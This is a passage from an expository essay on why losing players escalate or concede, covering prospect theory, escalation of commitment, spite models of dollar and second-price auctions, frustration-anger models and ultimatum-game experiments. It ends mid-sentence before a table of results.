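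Another difficulty is that total defeat may be much worse for a leader personally than a moderate one. Goemans and Fey acknowledge this but leave it out of their model. In the worked example, increasing the decider's loss in a disaster from 10 to 12.2 is enough to make the gamble no longer worthwhile. A leader who would lose her job after a moderate defeat and her life after a total one is well past that point.

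### People who take risks to avoid a loss

Psychologists have a different explanation for the same behavior, which can apply even when the loser bears every loss herself. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they had at the start. Each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before, so people below their reference point tend to seek risk. In one of their experiments, 80 percent of respondents preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent preferred the gamble, even though its average loss was larger, at 3,200.

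This makes people accept somewhat unfavorable gambles, but not terrible ones. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates of how people value losses and weigh probabilities, a losing player would prefer a 60 percent chance of losing 20 to a certain loss of 10, even though she loses an average of 12 by gambling. But if she had to bear the whole disaster in the worked example, she would value conceding at about −17 and gambling at about −99, so prospect theory can explain that gamble only if her losses are limited.

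It also gives the reference point a role that it doesn't have in the capped-loss account. Suppose the loser has come to regard the 10 as already gone. The 60 percent gamble now looks like a chance to win 10 or lose another 10, with the odds against her, and she refuses it, although only her reference point has changed. The prediction is clear in a laboratory, where the experimenter can describe the same payoffs in two ways. It is less useful for studying wars because, as Goemans and Fey point out, scholars have had trouble saying in advance where a leader's reference point lies.

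Barry Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, emphasized responsibility instead. He asked business students to divide a company's research money between its divisions. Some students chose a division to support, learned that it had done badly, and then had another $20 million to allocate. They gave that division about $13 million, much more than students gave when someone else had made the first choice or when the division had done well. Staw proposed that people invest more in a failing course of action to justify having chosen it. This theory, called escalation of commitment, unlike the other two, doesn't require the loser to be attracted to risk or protected from it.

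The three theories make different predictions about what happens when one condition changes.

| Change | Capped loss | Prospect theory | Escalation of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loser must bear the whole disaster | Stops | Stops if the gamble is terrible, continues if it is slightly unfavorable | Continues |
| The loser comes to regard the loss as already settled | Continues | Mostly stops | Continues |
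| Someone new takes over the decision | Continues if the newcomer has the same limit | Continues if the newcomer feels the same loss | Mostly stops |

Evidence from wars rarely shows whether leaders fight on because their own further losses are capped or because they want to justify earlier decisions. Prorok's responsible leaders had more punishment to fear, but they also had more to justify, so Staw could have predicted that they would concede less. The Strategy Bridge's *Prospect Theory and the Problem of Strategy* (2017) discusses a hypothesis that attackers prolong combat when they have larger reserves, and links it to a failure to accept sunk costs. The capped-loss account could also explain this behavior, even though an army with large reserves has plenty left to lose. The reserves don't belong to the leader who decides how to use them, and if she doesn't bear their loss, she too will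 go on fighting for as long as they last.

### Why deadlines matter

The capped loser in the worked example gets −8 from gambling and −10 from conceding, but she may not have to choose yet. Suppose she can hold her position for another round at no cost, and there is a 0.05 chance that her rival makes a mistake and hands her the win. If she can still gamble afterwards, waiting is worth

0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × (−8) = −7.1,

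which is better than gambling now. With two rounds to wait, the figure is about −6.2. She should therefore put off the gamble for as long as she can. At the last move, doing nothing means certain defeat at −10, so she gambles. The gamble is no better than it was before, but the alternative is worse.

She has to gamble while the gamble could still work, which may mean acting well before the end of the game. If waiting one round would reduce its chance of success from 10 percent to below about 5 percent, she should gamble immediately. Germany's leaders seem to have reasoned like this in January 1917. An Austro-Hungarian diplomat summarized their argument as "Time is against us", and reported that they believed the Central Powers could not continue after 1917 with any prospect of success. Waiting until defeat was imminent would have left the submarines too little time to affect the result.

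Without a limit on her losses, the loser in this example concedes even at the last move, since −89 is still worse than −10. Prospect theory predicts more gambling at a deadline because a likely loss becomes certain then, but only if the odds are better than in this example. Staw's theory gives no special importance to the last move.

The reputation view predicts nearly the opposite, that players fight hardest early on. If a loser becomes more aggressive just before a known final move, reputation is unlikely to be her main reason. She could still be spiteful, because her rival can't answer a last move. Experimenters who set deadlines, including those who put language models in simulated crises, can look at which move the loser chooses to help distinguish spite from having little left to lose. A player whose losses are capped picks the move most likely to win, even if it barely hurts her rival,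 and has no reason to prefer a more harmful move that can't win.

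## The view that losers value the rival's loss

A loser who wants her rival to do badly has a reason to make a harmful move that can't win. Economists model this motive by making her utility depend on her rival's profit as well as her own, and then work out what a rational player would do. In these models, the loser may give up some of her own profit to reduce her rival's because she wants that outcome, not because she is confused or carried away.

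### Three formulas

Waniek and colleagues give player *i*, who faces a rival *j*, the utility

*u*ᵢ = (1 − α)*p*ᵢ − α*p*ⱼ,

where *p*ᵢ is her own profit, *p*ⱼ is the rival's, and α is her spite coefficient, a number between 0 and 1. They take the formula from Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2005), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*. A player with α = 0 cares only about her own profit, and one with α = 1 cares only about her rival's loss. At α = 1/2 only the difference between the two profits matters to her.

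If she can pay *k* to lower her rival's profit by *h*, paying lowers her utility by (1 − α)*k* and the rival's loss raises it by α*h*, so she pays if *k*/*h* is below α/(1 − α). She will pay up to 1 for every 3 the rival loses when α = 1/4, up to 1 for every 1 when α = 1/2, and up to 3 for every 1 when α = 3/4. In the ultimatum game, a responder with α = 1/4 refuses any offer below a quarter of the sum, so she would turn down 2 out of 10.

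David Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998) makes the motive depend on who the rival is. His player adds to her own payoff the rival's payoff multiplied by

*w* = (*a*ᵢ + λ*a*ⱼ)/(1 + λ).

Here *a*ᵢ is her general goodwill and *a*ⱼ is the rival's, both between −1 and 1, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much her attitude depends on his. If she is indifferent to people in general (*a*ᵢ = 0), λ = 1/2 and her rival is nasty (*a*ⱼ = −0.9), then *w* is −0.3, and she will give up as much as 3 to make him lose 10. She would give something up to help a kind rival (*a*ⱼ = 0.9). She usually has to guess her rival's goodwill from how he plays.

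Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), assume that people dislike inequality. With two players, and *x* for money, the utility is

*x*ᵢ − *e* · max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − *g* · max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where *e* is how much she minds being behind and *g*, which is no larger than *e*, is how much she minds being ahead. A loser who pays *k* to take *h* from the winner narrows the gap by *h* − *k*, so she does it if *k*/*h* is below *e*/(1 + *e*). With *e* = 1/2 this limit is 1/3, the same as for a spiteful player with α = 1/4. As long as she stays behind, the two players will make identical choices. They differ once she is ahead, since the player who dislikes inequality then has no reason to do any more harm and the spiteful one does.

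In both of these older models, a loser harms her rival only when it costs her less than it costs the rival. In the earlier case, bidder A's last raise was certain to be topped and cost her and B 10 cents each, so it is not worthwhile under Levine's formula or Fehr and Schmidt's, however much A resents B. It is worthwhile under the first formula only if α is above 1/2.

### The dollar auction without spite

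O'Neill solved the dollar auction for two players who care only about their own money. Suppose bids go up in steps of 5 cents and each player has $2.50. A bid of $2.50 wins because the rival can't top it. A player who has bid $1.55 would rather raise to $2.50 than quit, since the raise costs another 95 cents and brings in a dollar. (At $1.50 the raise would cost exactly a dollar, and O'Neill assumes that an indifferent player doesn't bid.) So if one player reaches $1.55 first, the other should quit.

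Bidding $1.55 is therefore as good as winning, and the same argument applies to a bid of 60 cents. A player who has bid 60 cents would rather raise to $1.55 than quit, because the raise also costs 95 cents. Subtracting another 95 cents would give a negative bid, so the first player opens with 60 cents, the rival stays out, and the first player makes a profit of 40 cents.

If the prize is worth *s* steps and each player has a budget of *b* steps, the opening bid is the remainder of (*b* − 1)/(*s* − 1), plus 1. Here 49 divided by 19 leaves a remainder of 11, so the bid is 12 steps. A small change in the budgets can change the opening bid greatly. It should be 95 cents if both players have $2.85, but 5 cents if both have $2.90.

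O'Neill concluded that the dollar auction isn't inherently a trap but exploits some irrationality in the bidders. However, his solution requires each bidder to know exactly how much money the other has and to trust the other to reason backward from the last possible bid, which seems unlikely when the game is played at a party.

### Two spiteful bidders

Waniek and colleagues keep O'Neill's rules and change what the players want. Each player knows the other's spite coefficient. Their first step is to find the largest raise a player would make in order to win instead of quitting. If she quits with her bid at *x*ᵢ and her rival's at *x*ⱼ, her utility is α(*x*ⱼ − *s*) − (1 − α)*x*ᵢ. If she raises by *d* and wins, it is α*x*ⱼ + (1 − α)(*s* − *x*ᵢ − *d*). The second is larger by

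*s* − (1 − α)*d*,

so she is willing to make any raise below *s*/(1 − α).

The prize counts at its full value whatever α is, because she gets (1 − α)*s* from having it and α*s* from keeping it from her rival. Each dollar she spends counts as only 1 − α dollars. For a one-dollar prize, the limit is $1 without spite, $1.33 with α = 1/4, $2 with α = 1/2 and $4 with α = 3/4.

Suppose both players have α = 1/4. The largest worthwhile raise in 5-cent steps is now $1.30, so a player who has bid $1.20 would go to $2.50 rather than quit. O'Neill's calculation then gives an opening bid of $1.20, which is more than the prize. If the first player opened with 60 cents instead, her rival would answer with $1.20. That would cost him 20 cents and turn her gain of 40 cents into a loss of 60, and he is willing to pay up to a third of the damage he does to her. So she doesn't bid. He faces the same problem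 on his turn and doesn't bid either, so the auctioneer keeps the dollar.

Mild spite therefore doesn't produce a fight here, but it costs the players 40 cents that one of them could have made. With other budgets, Waniek and colleagues find that two mildly spiteful players usually stop after a single bid, as O'Neill's players do.

The behavior changes at α = 1/2 because of what happens when both players raise by the same amount *d*. Each one's profit falls by *d*, and each one's utility changes by

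−(1 − α)*d* + α*d* = (2α − 1)*d*.

Below 1/2 this is negative and both players would prefer a shorter fight, while above 1/2 it is positive and both would prefer a longer one. The players now top each other's bids by 5 cents until one reaches $1.50, and the other then ends the auction by bidding $2.50.

They stop there because the last jump costs the winner $1.50 after counting the prize. If the rival has bid only $1.40, jumping would mean losing more than he does, so it is better to raise a little and leave the jump to him. If he has bid $1.50, raising a little means that she pays $1.55 for nothing while he jumps and loses $1.50. In the end each has lost $1.50. With α = 3/4, each counts this as a gain worth 75 cents. (At exactly 1/2 each gets zero, the same as if nobody had bid, so they have no positive reason to start.)

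The auctioneer collects $4, which is within the range of three to five dollars that Shubik reported, but only because the budgets happen to be $2.50. With budgets of $10, the bids would end at $10 and $9, and the auctioneer would collect $19. Shubik's guests presumably had more than $2.50 on them, and they stopped bidding before their money ran out. His parties therefore escalated less than strong spite on both sides predicts, but more than mild spite does.

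If only one player is strongly spiteful, the other usually doesn't bid at all. Say her coefficient is 3/4 and his is 1/4. If he lets her have the dollar for 5 cents, he loses 24 cents in utility because he envies her profit of 95 cents, but if he fought to the end he would lose 75. He would fight only if his coefficient were above about 0.38. So a player known to be strongly spiteful makes 95 cents against a mild opponent and loses $1.50 against someone like herself. As with the bad-tempered responder in the ultimatum game, her disposition benefits her if other people know about it and don't share it.

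### A spiteful bidder nobody suspects

A bidder who doesn't know her rival is spiteful is in much more danger. In *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015) consider a selfish bidder who follows O'Neill's strategy because she believes her rival is selfish too.

Each bidder has a budget of $2.50. She opens at 60 cents, expecting him to stay out, but he bids 65 cents. She then bids $1.55, following O'Neill's reasoning that no selfish rival would continue after that. He bids $2.50. He pays $2.50 for a dollar and so loses $1.50, slightly less than the $1.55 she loses. He would have played the same way with any α above 1/2.

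A less spiteful rival can also gain by answering her 60 cents with $1.55 straight away, which makes her quit. This costs him 55 cents and lowers her profit by a dollar, from a gain of 40 cents to a loss of 60. By the price rule, the bid is worthwhile if α is above about 0.35, so at α = 1/4 he lets her have the dollar.

The victim can lose more when she has more money than her attacker. Suppose he cares only about her loss, and she has $2.50. If he has $2.55, she bids 95 cents, he bids a dollar, and she quits because she can't outlast him, losing 95 cents. If he has only $2.45, she knows she can win, so she keeps going and ends up paying $2.50 for the dollar, a loss of $1.50. Waniek and colleagues suggest that a player like the attacker should hide both his preferences and the size of his budget.

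She does badly because she never revises her opinion of him, even after he bids 65 cents, which no selfish player would have done. That is a strong assumption even for a single auction, and it is implausible over a long series. *Repeated Dollar Auctions* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and Michalak, 2016) replaces her with a learning program that plays many auctions against the same opponent and gives more weight to strategies that have done well. After each auction, the program can also work out what it would have earned by quitting earlier. Its total shortfall against the best fixed strategy grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so over a hundred times as many auctions, the average shortfall per auction is about a tenth as large. Never bidding is a fixed strategy that earns zero, so if the program can try it, even a malicious opponent can't make the program lose much per auction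 in the long run.

### Auctions in which the loser sets the price

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a losing bidder can raise the price her rival pays. This costs her nothing as long as she still loses, whereas in the dollar auction harming her rival costs her money because she must pay her own bid even when she loses.

*Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* gives the example of two bidders who value an object at 800 and 700 yen and know each other's values. The second bidder expects to lose. If she bids 750 instead of 700, she cuts the winner's surplus from 100 to 50 at no cost to herself. But if he anticipates this, he could bid 740, giving up his remaining 50, and she would have to pay 740 for something worth 700 to her.

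If both bidders are spiteful enough, the object can go to the one who values it less. This happens when the product of the two bidders' α/(1 − α) ratios is more than 1. If they are equally spiteful, α must be above 1/2, which is also the threshold for the long fights in the dollar auction.

Bidders usually don't know each other's values, so a bidder who expects to lose can't be sure that she will. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) calculates how high she should bid. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and she cares as much about reducing her rival's surplus as about increasing her own (α = 1/2). If the rival bids his true value, a bidder with value *v* should bid (*v* + 1)/2, so with a value of 0.4 she bids 0.7. If his value is between 0.4 and 0.7, she wins and overpays, but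 if it is higher, he wins and pays 0.7 instead of 0.4.

If both bidders are spiteful in this way, each bids (2*v* + 1)/3, so a bidder who values the object at 0.4 bids 0.6. Bidders with lower values are more likely to lose, and they exaggerate their bids more. Someone to whom the object is worthless still bids a third of the maximum, purely to raise the price her rival pays. Someone with the highest possible value bids exactly that value, because she expects to win and her bid won't affect what anyone else pays.

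In a first-price auction the winner pays her own bid, so a loser can't affect the price. Spite still raises bids, because winning keeps the object from the rival. In the same example, bidders offer two-thirds of their value instead of half. But here the bidders with high values exaggerate most. In a rising auction with several bidders, Morgan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which people drop out at their true value until two are left. The last person to drop out sets the price, so only the final two have a spiteful reason to stay in.

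In the example, spite benefits sellers by raising average revenue from 0.33 to 0.44 in the first-price auction and to 0.56 in the second-price auction. Brandt and colleagues show that the second-price auction brings in more than the first-price one whenever bidders are even slightly spiteful, unless they don't care about their own profit at all. They also find that revealing everyone's values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones.

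### Escalation without spite

One objection to the spite view is that spite may not be needed to explain why bidders fight. Waniek and colleagues turned to spite because rational bidders never fight in O'Neill's model, but small changes to its assumptions are enough to make selfish bidders fight too.

Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, confirmed that rational players shouldn't bid against each other in O'Neill's version. In a more general version, he found equilibria in which they do. Both sides are firm at first, then become conciliatory and draw with equal bids. Waniek and colleagues attribute this result to mixed strategies, in which players choose their moves partly at random. They also cite a proof from 1992 that the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation if the players are unsure how strong the other is, since they fight to find out. According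 to *On the Rationality of Escalation*, continuing to bid is rational in the version with no last move as long as the bidder assumes the other will always stop.

These results make a high final price very weak evidence of spite, but they don't show that spite is absent. The explanations make different predictions. If players fight because they are uncertain about each other's strength, showing each player the other's budget should end the fight. Two strongly spiteful players would keep bidding, and their final bids would be a dollar apart, while the players in Leininger's equilibria end with equal bids. The clearest evidence of spite would be a raise that the loser knows can't win, which none of these theories can explain.

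### What the coefficient may be measuring

A researcher can nearly always find a value of α that improves the fit to a set of bids, so a better fit doesn't show that the bidders were spiteful. Morgan and colleagues prove that in first-price auctions their model fits the data exactly as well as the usual explanation, that bidders are risk-averse and bid high to avoid missing out. In the two-bidder example, a bidder who values money by its square root, a common way to describe risk aversion, offers two-thirds of her value, as the spiteful bidder does, and no amount of data from such auctions could distinguish the two.

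Second-price auctions can separate spite from risk aversion, because only spite gives bidders a reason to bid above their value. Morgan and colleagues also suggest comparing bids against people with bids against machines. A risk-averse bidder should treat the two alike, while a spiteful one should have less reason to mind a machine's gains. People may also overbid because they enjoy winning. If so, they should overbid by the same amount whatever the object is worth to them, whereas spiteful bidders in a second-price auction overbid less as their value rises.

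A bidder may also want her rival to lose money for practical reasons. In a market with few firms, a competitor who overpays today may be weaker tomorrow. Sharma and Sandholm (2010), in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions*, count such long-term benefits as a source of spite, along with psychological ones. The distinction makes no difference when predicting a single auction, but it matters when predicting what happens if conditions change. A firm that harms its rival for later profit should stop if it is about to leave the market, while a firm whose owner simply wants the harm has no reason to stop. Similarly, a contest that rewards players only for the difference between their scores in effect gives them an α of 1/2, whatever they would want outside the contest.

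The simple formula also does little to explain how defeat affects spite. The coefficient is the same at the first bid as at the last, so a player who would pay 1 to destroy 3 after losing would have paid the same before the game began, even if the rival had done nothing to her. Losing only takes away the other things she could have spent her money on. This may describe some people, but most of us expect a loser to be angrier with a rival who cheated her than with one who was lucky. Levine's formula partly allows for this, because the player's attitude depends on what the rival is like. The model in *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* allows for more, because spite depends on what the rival has bid, but neither includes how much the loser had hoped to win.

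## The view that frustration and blame drive escalation

Someone who loses a prize she was sure of winning is usually angrier than someone who never expected to get it. Dollard and other psychologists proposed in 1939 that frustration leads to aggression, and Berkowitz later remarked that people who don't expect to reach a goal can't be disappointed when they miss it. Battigalli and colleagues start from these ideas and build this link between expectation and anger into a player's utility.

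### From disappointment to harm

In their model, frustration is the gap between the payoff a player first expected and the best payoff she now believes she can get:

*F* = max(0, payoff first expected − best payoff now attainable).

A player who expected a payoff of 10 and can still get 10 some other way isn't frustrated. A player making the first move isn't frustrated either, because nothing has disappointed her yet.

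A frustrated player chooses the action that maximizes

(own payoff) − θ*B* × (rival's payoff),

where θ is her sensitivity to anger and *B* is the part of her frustration that she blames on the rival, which can't be more than *F*. Suppose for now that she blames him for all of it. If she can pay *k* to take *h* from him, she does so when *k*/*h* is below θ*F*. This is the price rule for a spiteful player with θ*F* in place of α/(1 − α), except that θ*F* is zero when the game starts and grows as her hopes fall.

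In the small ultimatum game described earlier, the fair offer gives each player 2, and the greedy one gives the responder 1 and the proposer 3. If the responder was sure she would get the fair offer but gets the greedy one, her frustration is 2 − 1 = 1. Accepting is then worth 1 − θ × 1 × 3 to her and refusing is worth 0, so she refuses if θ is above 1/3.

If she was sure she would get the greedy offer, she expected at most 1 and can still get 1, so her frustration is zero and she accepts however large θ is.

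Between these extremes, her own plan matters. Suppose she thinks there is a chance *q* of a greedy offer and plans to accept one with probability *a*. She first expects 2(1 − *q*) + *qa*, so after a greedy offer her frustration is

*F* = 2(1 − *q*) + *qa* − 1.

If θ = 1/2, she refuses a greedy offer when her frustration *F* is above 2/3. Suppose also that *q* = 1/4. If she planned to accept a greedy offer, she expected some money even from a greedy proposer, so her frustration is 0.75 and she refuses. If she planned to refuse, she expected less, so her frustration is only 0.5 and she accepts. She would therefore not carry out either plan. The only plan consistent with her later feelings is to accept with probability 2/3, which makes her frustration exactly 2/3 and leaves her indifferent between accepting and refusing.

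Under the formula, a losing lottery ticket that had a one-in-a-million chance of $10 million causes a frustration of 10, the same as being sure of $10 and getting nothing. Few people would be equally upset in both cases. Battigalli and colleagues mention comparisons of this kind and say they are agnostic about whether the formula is correct in such cases.

### Whom the loser blames

Battigalli and colleagues define three kinds of anger, which differ in how much frustration the loser directs at each of the other players.

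With *simple anger*, she becomes equally hostile to everyone in the game, so *B* = *F* for each of them. In the paper's example, a handyman works beside an apprentice, and on most days both earn 2. On a bad day the handyman hits his thumb with a hammer and can earn only 1. He can then leave the apprentice with 2 or lash out at him, which leaves them both with nothing. If the handyman was nearly sure of a good day, his frustration is about 1. He would have to give up 1 to take away 2, so he lashes out if θ is above about 1/2. Psychologists call this displaced aggression.

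With *anger from blaming behavior*, she blames the other player for however much more she could have had if he had acted differently, up to the limit of her frustration. The apprentice did nothing, so the handyman leaves him alone whatever θ is. The proposer in the ultimatum game could have given the responder 2, so she blames him for all of her frustration. In a game with only a proposer and a responder, this kind of anger and simple anger always lead to the same choices.

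This rule works badly when several people are responsible. If a man walks out of a building and three people each throw a bucket of water at him, he would still have been soaked if any one of them had held back, so by this rule he can't blame any of them. Battigalli and colleagues point this out themselves, and suggest that he might blame the group or divide the blame among its members.

With *anger from blaming intentions*, the responder's blame depends on what she thinks the proposer meant to do. Suppose she was sure of a fair offer, gets a greedy one, and concludes that he had planned a fair offer with probability 0.9 and slipped. On average he planned to give her 1.9 when he could have planned to give her 2, so she blames him for only 0.1. She now refuses only if θ is above 3.3, ten times the earlier threshold.

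These definitions matter for a losing player because rivals cause defeat to different degrees. Bidders may be equally frustrated whether they lose to a better-funded opponent, because an opponent broke an agreement, or on a coin toss. Under simple anger, they should retaliate equally in all three cases. Under the other two definitions, a bidder who loses on a coin toss has nobody to blame.

### When the proposer can see it coming

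If both players predict each other correctly and neither chooses at random, nobody in the ultimatum game gets angry. However prone to anger the responder is (however high θ is), there is an equilibrium in which the proposer makes the greedy offer and she, having expected it, accepts. If θ is at least 1/3, there is another in which he makes the fair offer because she would refuse the greedy one. Refusals happen only in a third kind of equilibrium, where the players randomize. With θ = 1/2, the proposer makes the greedy offer a quarter of the time, and the responder refuses a third of his greedy offers.

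Surprisingly, the proposer in this third equilibrium makes greedy offers more often when the responder has a worse temper, because a more irritable responder has to start with lower expectations if she is going to accept anything. With θ = 1, the proposer is greedy half the time. The responder's average payoff is about 1.67 when θ is 1/2 and 1.33 when θ is 1, and it approaches 1 as θ grows.

An angry responder's payoff never falls below the 1 that a calm responder gets, in line with the theorem that anger doesn't cost a second mover money. The proof starts with the move the first mover would make against a calm opponent. If he makes it and she expected it, she isn't frustrated and gets the calm responder's payoff. If he avoids it, he must expect her to punish it. She would punish it only if it left her with less than she had expected, so she must have expected more than the calm responder's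 payoff. In equilibrium her expectations are correct, so she gets more.

Anger acts as a commitment here only while the players expect it to work. A responder who has come to expect greedy offers loses the frustration that made her threat credible. Anger from blaming intentions deters even less. In the kind of equilibrium that Battigalli and colleagues use, players treat any unexpected move as a slip, so the responder forgives a greedy offer and the proposer can exploit her. Battigalli and colleagues say they find this feature questionable, and a real responder would probably conclude that the proposer made the offer on purpose.

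The theorem also fails when more people are involved. Suppose Ann can deal with Bob, which gives her 7, Bob 1 and Darryl 3, or with Darryl, which gives her 6 and the two men 2 each. The man she chooses can veto the deal, leaving all three with nothing. If everyone is calm, she deals with Bob. But if Bob expects her to deal with Darryl, and would be angry enough to veto if she chose him instead, she deals with Darryl. Compared with the calm case, Bob gains 1 and Darryl loses 1, even if Darryl has an equally bad temper.

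### Longer contests

The model covers only two-stage games, but its formula can be tried on the dollar auction. Suppose A opens with 5 cents, expecting to win the dollar and make 95 cents. If she then learns that B will top every bid, her best option is to quit and lose the 5 cents, so her frustration is $1.00. If she learns this only after bidding 95 cents, she loses 95 cents by quitting, and her frustration is $1.90.

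A futile raise costs A and B 10 cents each, so she makes it if θ*F* is above 1. With θ = 0.7, she would quit if she found out about B early, but would raise out of anger if she had already bid more than about 48 cents. (To have bid that much, she must first have had some other reason, such as hoping that B would quit.)

On this view, sunk costs matter again because they widen the gap between what A hoped for and what she can get. She should also become more aggressive as the auction goes on, whereas a player protecting a reputation should fight hardest early.

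Both predictions hold only if A keeps comparing her position with what she expected at the start. If she gets used to losing as the bids rise, her frustration shrinks. Prospect theory has the same problem, because its reference point can also shift.

Anger may also affect how well a player thinks, which the model leaves out. *Anger and Strategic Behavior* (2020) finds that anger can impair strategic thinking. In its experiment, researchers made some subjects angry before a game that rewards predicting what others will guess. Battigalli and colleagues discuss a related experiment by Gneezy and Imas, in which one player could anger another by making him stay behind to do boring tasks. The angered player did better in a contest of strength and worse in one that required calm reasoning. An angry bidder might therefore keep raising because she has misjudged her chances, without wanting to hurt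 anyone.

### A test with the ultimatum game

Battigalli later helped test his model. In *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game*, Aina, Battigalli and Gamba (2020) had 352 students at Bocconi University play a small ultimatum game once and anonymously. Before playing, each responder guessed how many of the other ten proposers in the room would make the fair offer.

The experiment varied how much the fair offer was worth to the responder (€8 or €11, with all other payoffs unchanged) and when responders decided. Some decided after seeing a greedy offer, while others had to say in advance what they would do if one came. In the model, someone who decides in advance can't be frustrated, because nothing has gone wrong yet. These are the percentages of responders who refused the greedy offer.

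| | Fair offer worth €8 | Fair offer worth €11 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided after seeing the greedy offer | 49 | 43 |
| Decided in advance | 27 | 21 |

As the model predicts, responders refused about twice as often when they had actually seen the greedy offer. But raising the value of the fair offer should also have led to more refusals in the top row, and it didn't. Responders in both of those groups put the chance of a fair offer at 54 percent on average, so the €11 group expected about €1.60 more than the €8 group and should have been more disappointed.

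This was the more important prediction, because it is where the model differs most from theories in which only the available outcomes matter. But the result is imprecise, since only 72 responders in the top row received a greedy offer. At the 95 percent confidence level, the data are consistent with an increase in refusals of up to about 18 percentage points.

Aina and colleagues suggest that weaker moral outrage cancelled out the extra frustration. The fair offer was an equal split at €8 but gave the responder more than the proposer at €11, so a proposer who avoided it at €11 may have seemed less unfair. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. If it is right, the responders were angry about unfairness as well as about missing a payoff they expected, and the formula counts only the missed payoff.

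The responders' guesses give the model more support. Among those who saw a greedy offer, those who refused had put the chance of a fair offer at 62 percent, compared with 42 percent for those who accepted. But there was a similar gap among those who decided in advance (67 against 51 percent), where the model predicts none. Those responders may have imagined how frustrated they would be. However, people who think fairness is normal may both expect fair offers and refuse unfair ones on principle, without being frustrated. The experimenters measured expectations but didn't control them, so they can't rule out this explanation.

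Other researchers have changed people's expectations directly. Battigalli and colleagues cite a study by Sanfey (2009), in which students who were told that a typical offer was $4 to $5 refused low offers more often than students who were told it was $1 to $2. This information may also have changed what the students considered fair. A series of experiments by van Winden and others helps separate the effects of expectations and fairness. In their game, one player claims part of another's income, and the victim can destroy some of that income in response. Victims' anger depended on how far the claim exceeded what they had expected, while how far it exceeded what they called fair had no significant effect.

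The competing theories don't explain the Bocconi results much better. Fehr and Schmidt's players, who dislike inequality, should ignore the value of the fair offer, as these responders seemed to. But they should also make the same choice whether or not they have seen the greedy offer, and these responders didn't. A theory of reciprocity, in which responders punish unkindness, wrongly predicts more refusals at €11 for both kinds of responder, since a greedy proposer is then withholding more.

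The effect of seeing the offer first may not be reliable either. Aina and colleagues report that a 2004 analysis of many ultimatum experiments found that people refused more often when they decided in advance. They point out that those experiments asked responders for the lowest offer they would accept, which might have encouraged people to state a tough demand as if they were still bargaining.

Proposers made greedy offers about as often to responders who would see the offer first as to those who decided in advance, so the prospect of anger didn't seem to deter them. They expected the responders who saw the offer first to refuse 27 to 30 percent of the time, but the true figures were 43 and 49 percent. The theorem doesn't cover proposers who underestimate anger, as these did. Each refusal left both sides with nothing.

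### Losing with nobody to blame

The clearest failed prediction concerns simple anger. Persson (2018), in *Testing the impact of frustration and anger when responsibility is low*, tested situations, including the handyman's, in which the possible victim had little or no responsibility for the bad outcome. Subjects who got less than they expected reported negative emotions, much as the model predicts, but in the handyman's situation they didn't punish the bystander. When chance and another player's choice together determined the payoff, subjects' feelings also had little effect on how they punished.

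So frustration alone doesn't seem to make people pay to harm someone, at least with the sums used in laboratory experiments. The University of Groningen's *Not personality, but context determines how people respond to frustration* (2025) reports a similar conclusion from Maximilian Agostini's doctoral research. He combined earlier studies with new experiments and found that frustrated people tend to direct their behavior at the goal and source of their frustration.

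People aren't very careful about assigning blame, however. In an experiment by Gurdal and others, described by Battigalli and colleagues, an agent chose between a safe and a risky option on an investor's behalf. Many investors punished the agent for taking the risk only when it turned out badly, which was a matter of luck. This fits blame for behavior, since the safe option would have left the investor better off, but not blame for intentions, since the agent's intentions were the same either way. Gurdal's team didn't measure the investors' expectations, so this is only indirect evidence for the model.

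Outside the laboratory, though, there is evidence that frustration can lead people to attack bystanders. The economists David Card and Gordon Dahl (2011) compared police reports of domestic violence with the results of American football games. Reports of men assaulting their wives rose when the local team had been the favorite and lost. The wives had no part in the defeat, so this looks like displaced aggression, and it depends on expectations roughly as the frustration formula predicts. Card and Dahl interpret it using Kőszegi and Rabin's theory that people feel a loss when they get less than they expected. That theory explains why the men were upset but not why they wanted to hurt someone else, which simple anger does account for.

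The football result and Persson's may both be correct. Police reports capture the most violent reactions in a large population, and a small number of men could produce the increase even if nearly everyone else behaved like Persson's subjects. A laboratory experiment measures what typical people do over small amounts of money, and could easily miss such a group. Domestic violence also usually has a history, so some of these men may have blamed their wives for other things. Finally, the model defines frustration only in terms of a player's own material payoff, so the definition would have to be broadened to cover a fan who hadn't bet on the game.

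The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of this view. A defeated player is most likely to pay to hurt a rival if she expected to do better and the rival's own choice caused her to fall short. If she lost by chance, she may be just as upset, but most people in her position don't retaliate against whoever happens to be available.

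## What experiments with people show about escalating and conceding

To separate the possible motives for refusing a low offer, experimenters change the rules so that refusing no longer serves one of those motives, then count how many people still refuse.

### Refusals that can't hurt the proposer

In the *impunity game*, a responder who refuses an offer loses her own share, but the proposer keeps his. In the private version, he never learns that she refused. She has no reason to refuse under any of the formulas in the earlier sections. A spiteful or angry player gains nothing by refusing, because the proposer's payoff doesn't change, and a player who dislikes inequality only widens the gap.

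Some people refuse anyway. Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues, in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (2009), found that 30 to 40 percent of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60 to 70 percent in the ordinary ultimatum game. The rate was similar in the private version. The researchers think anger commits people to behaving consistently, whatever that achieves in a particular case.

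In *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) suspected that these responders still had an audience, since they could have thought the experimenters knew their choices. Ma's team gave each of 427 students in Hefei an envelope containing an offer, which for 355 of them was 2 yuan out of 10. Each student decided in a cubicle, either alone or with an experimenter watching, and dropped the sealed envelope into a ballot box. These are the percentages who refused the 2 yuan.

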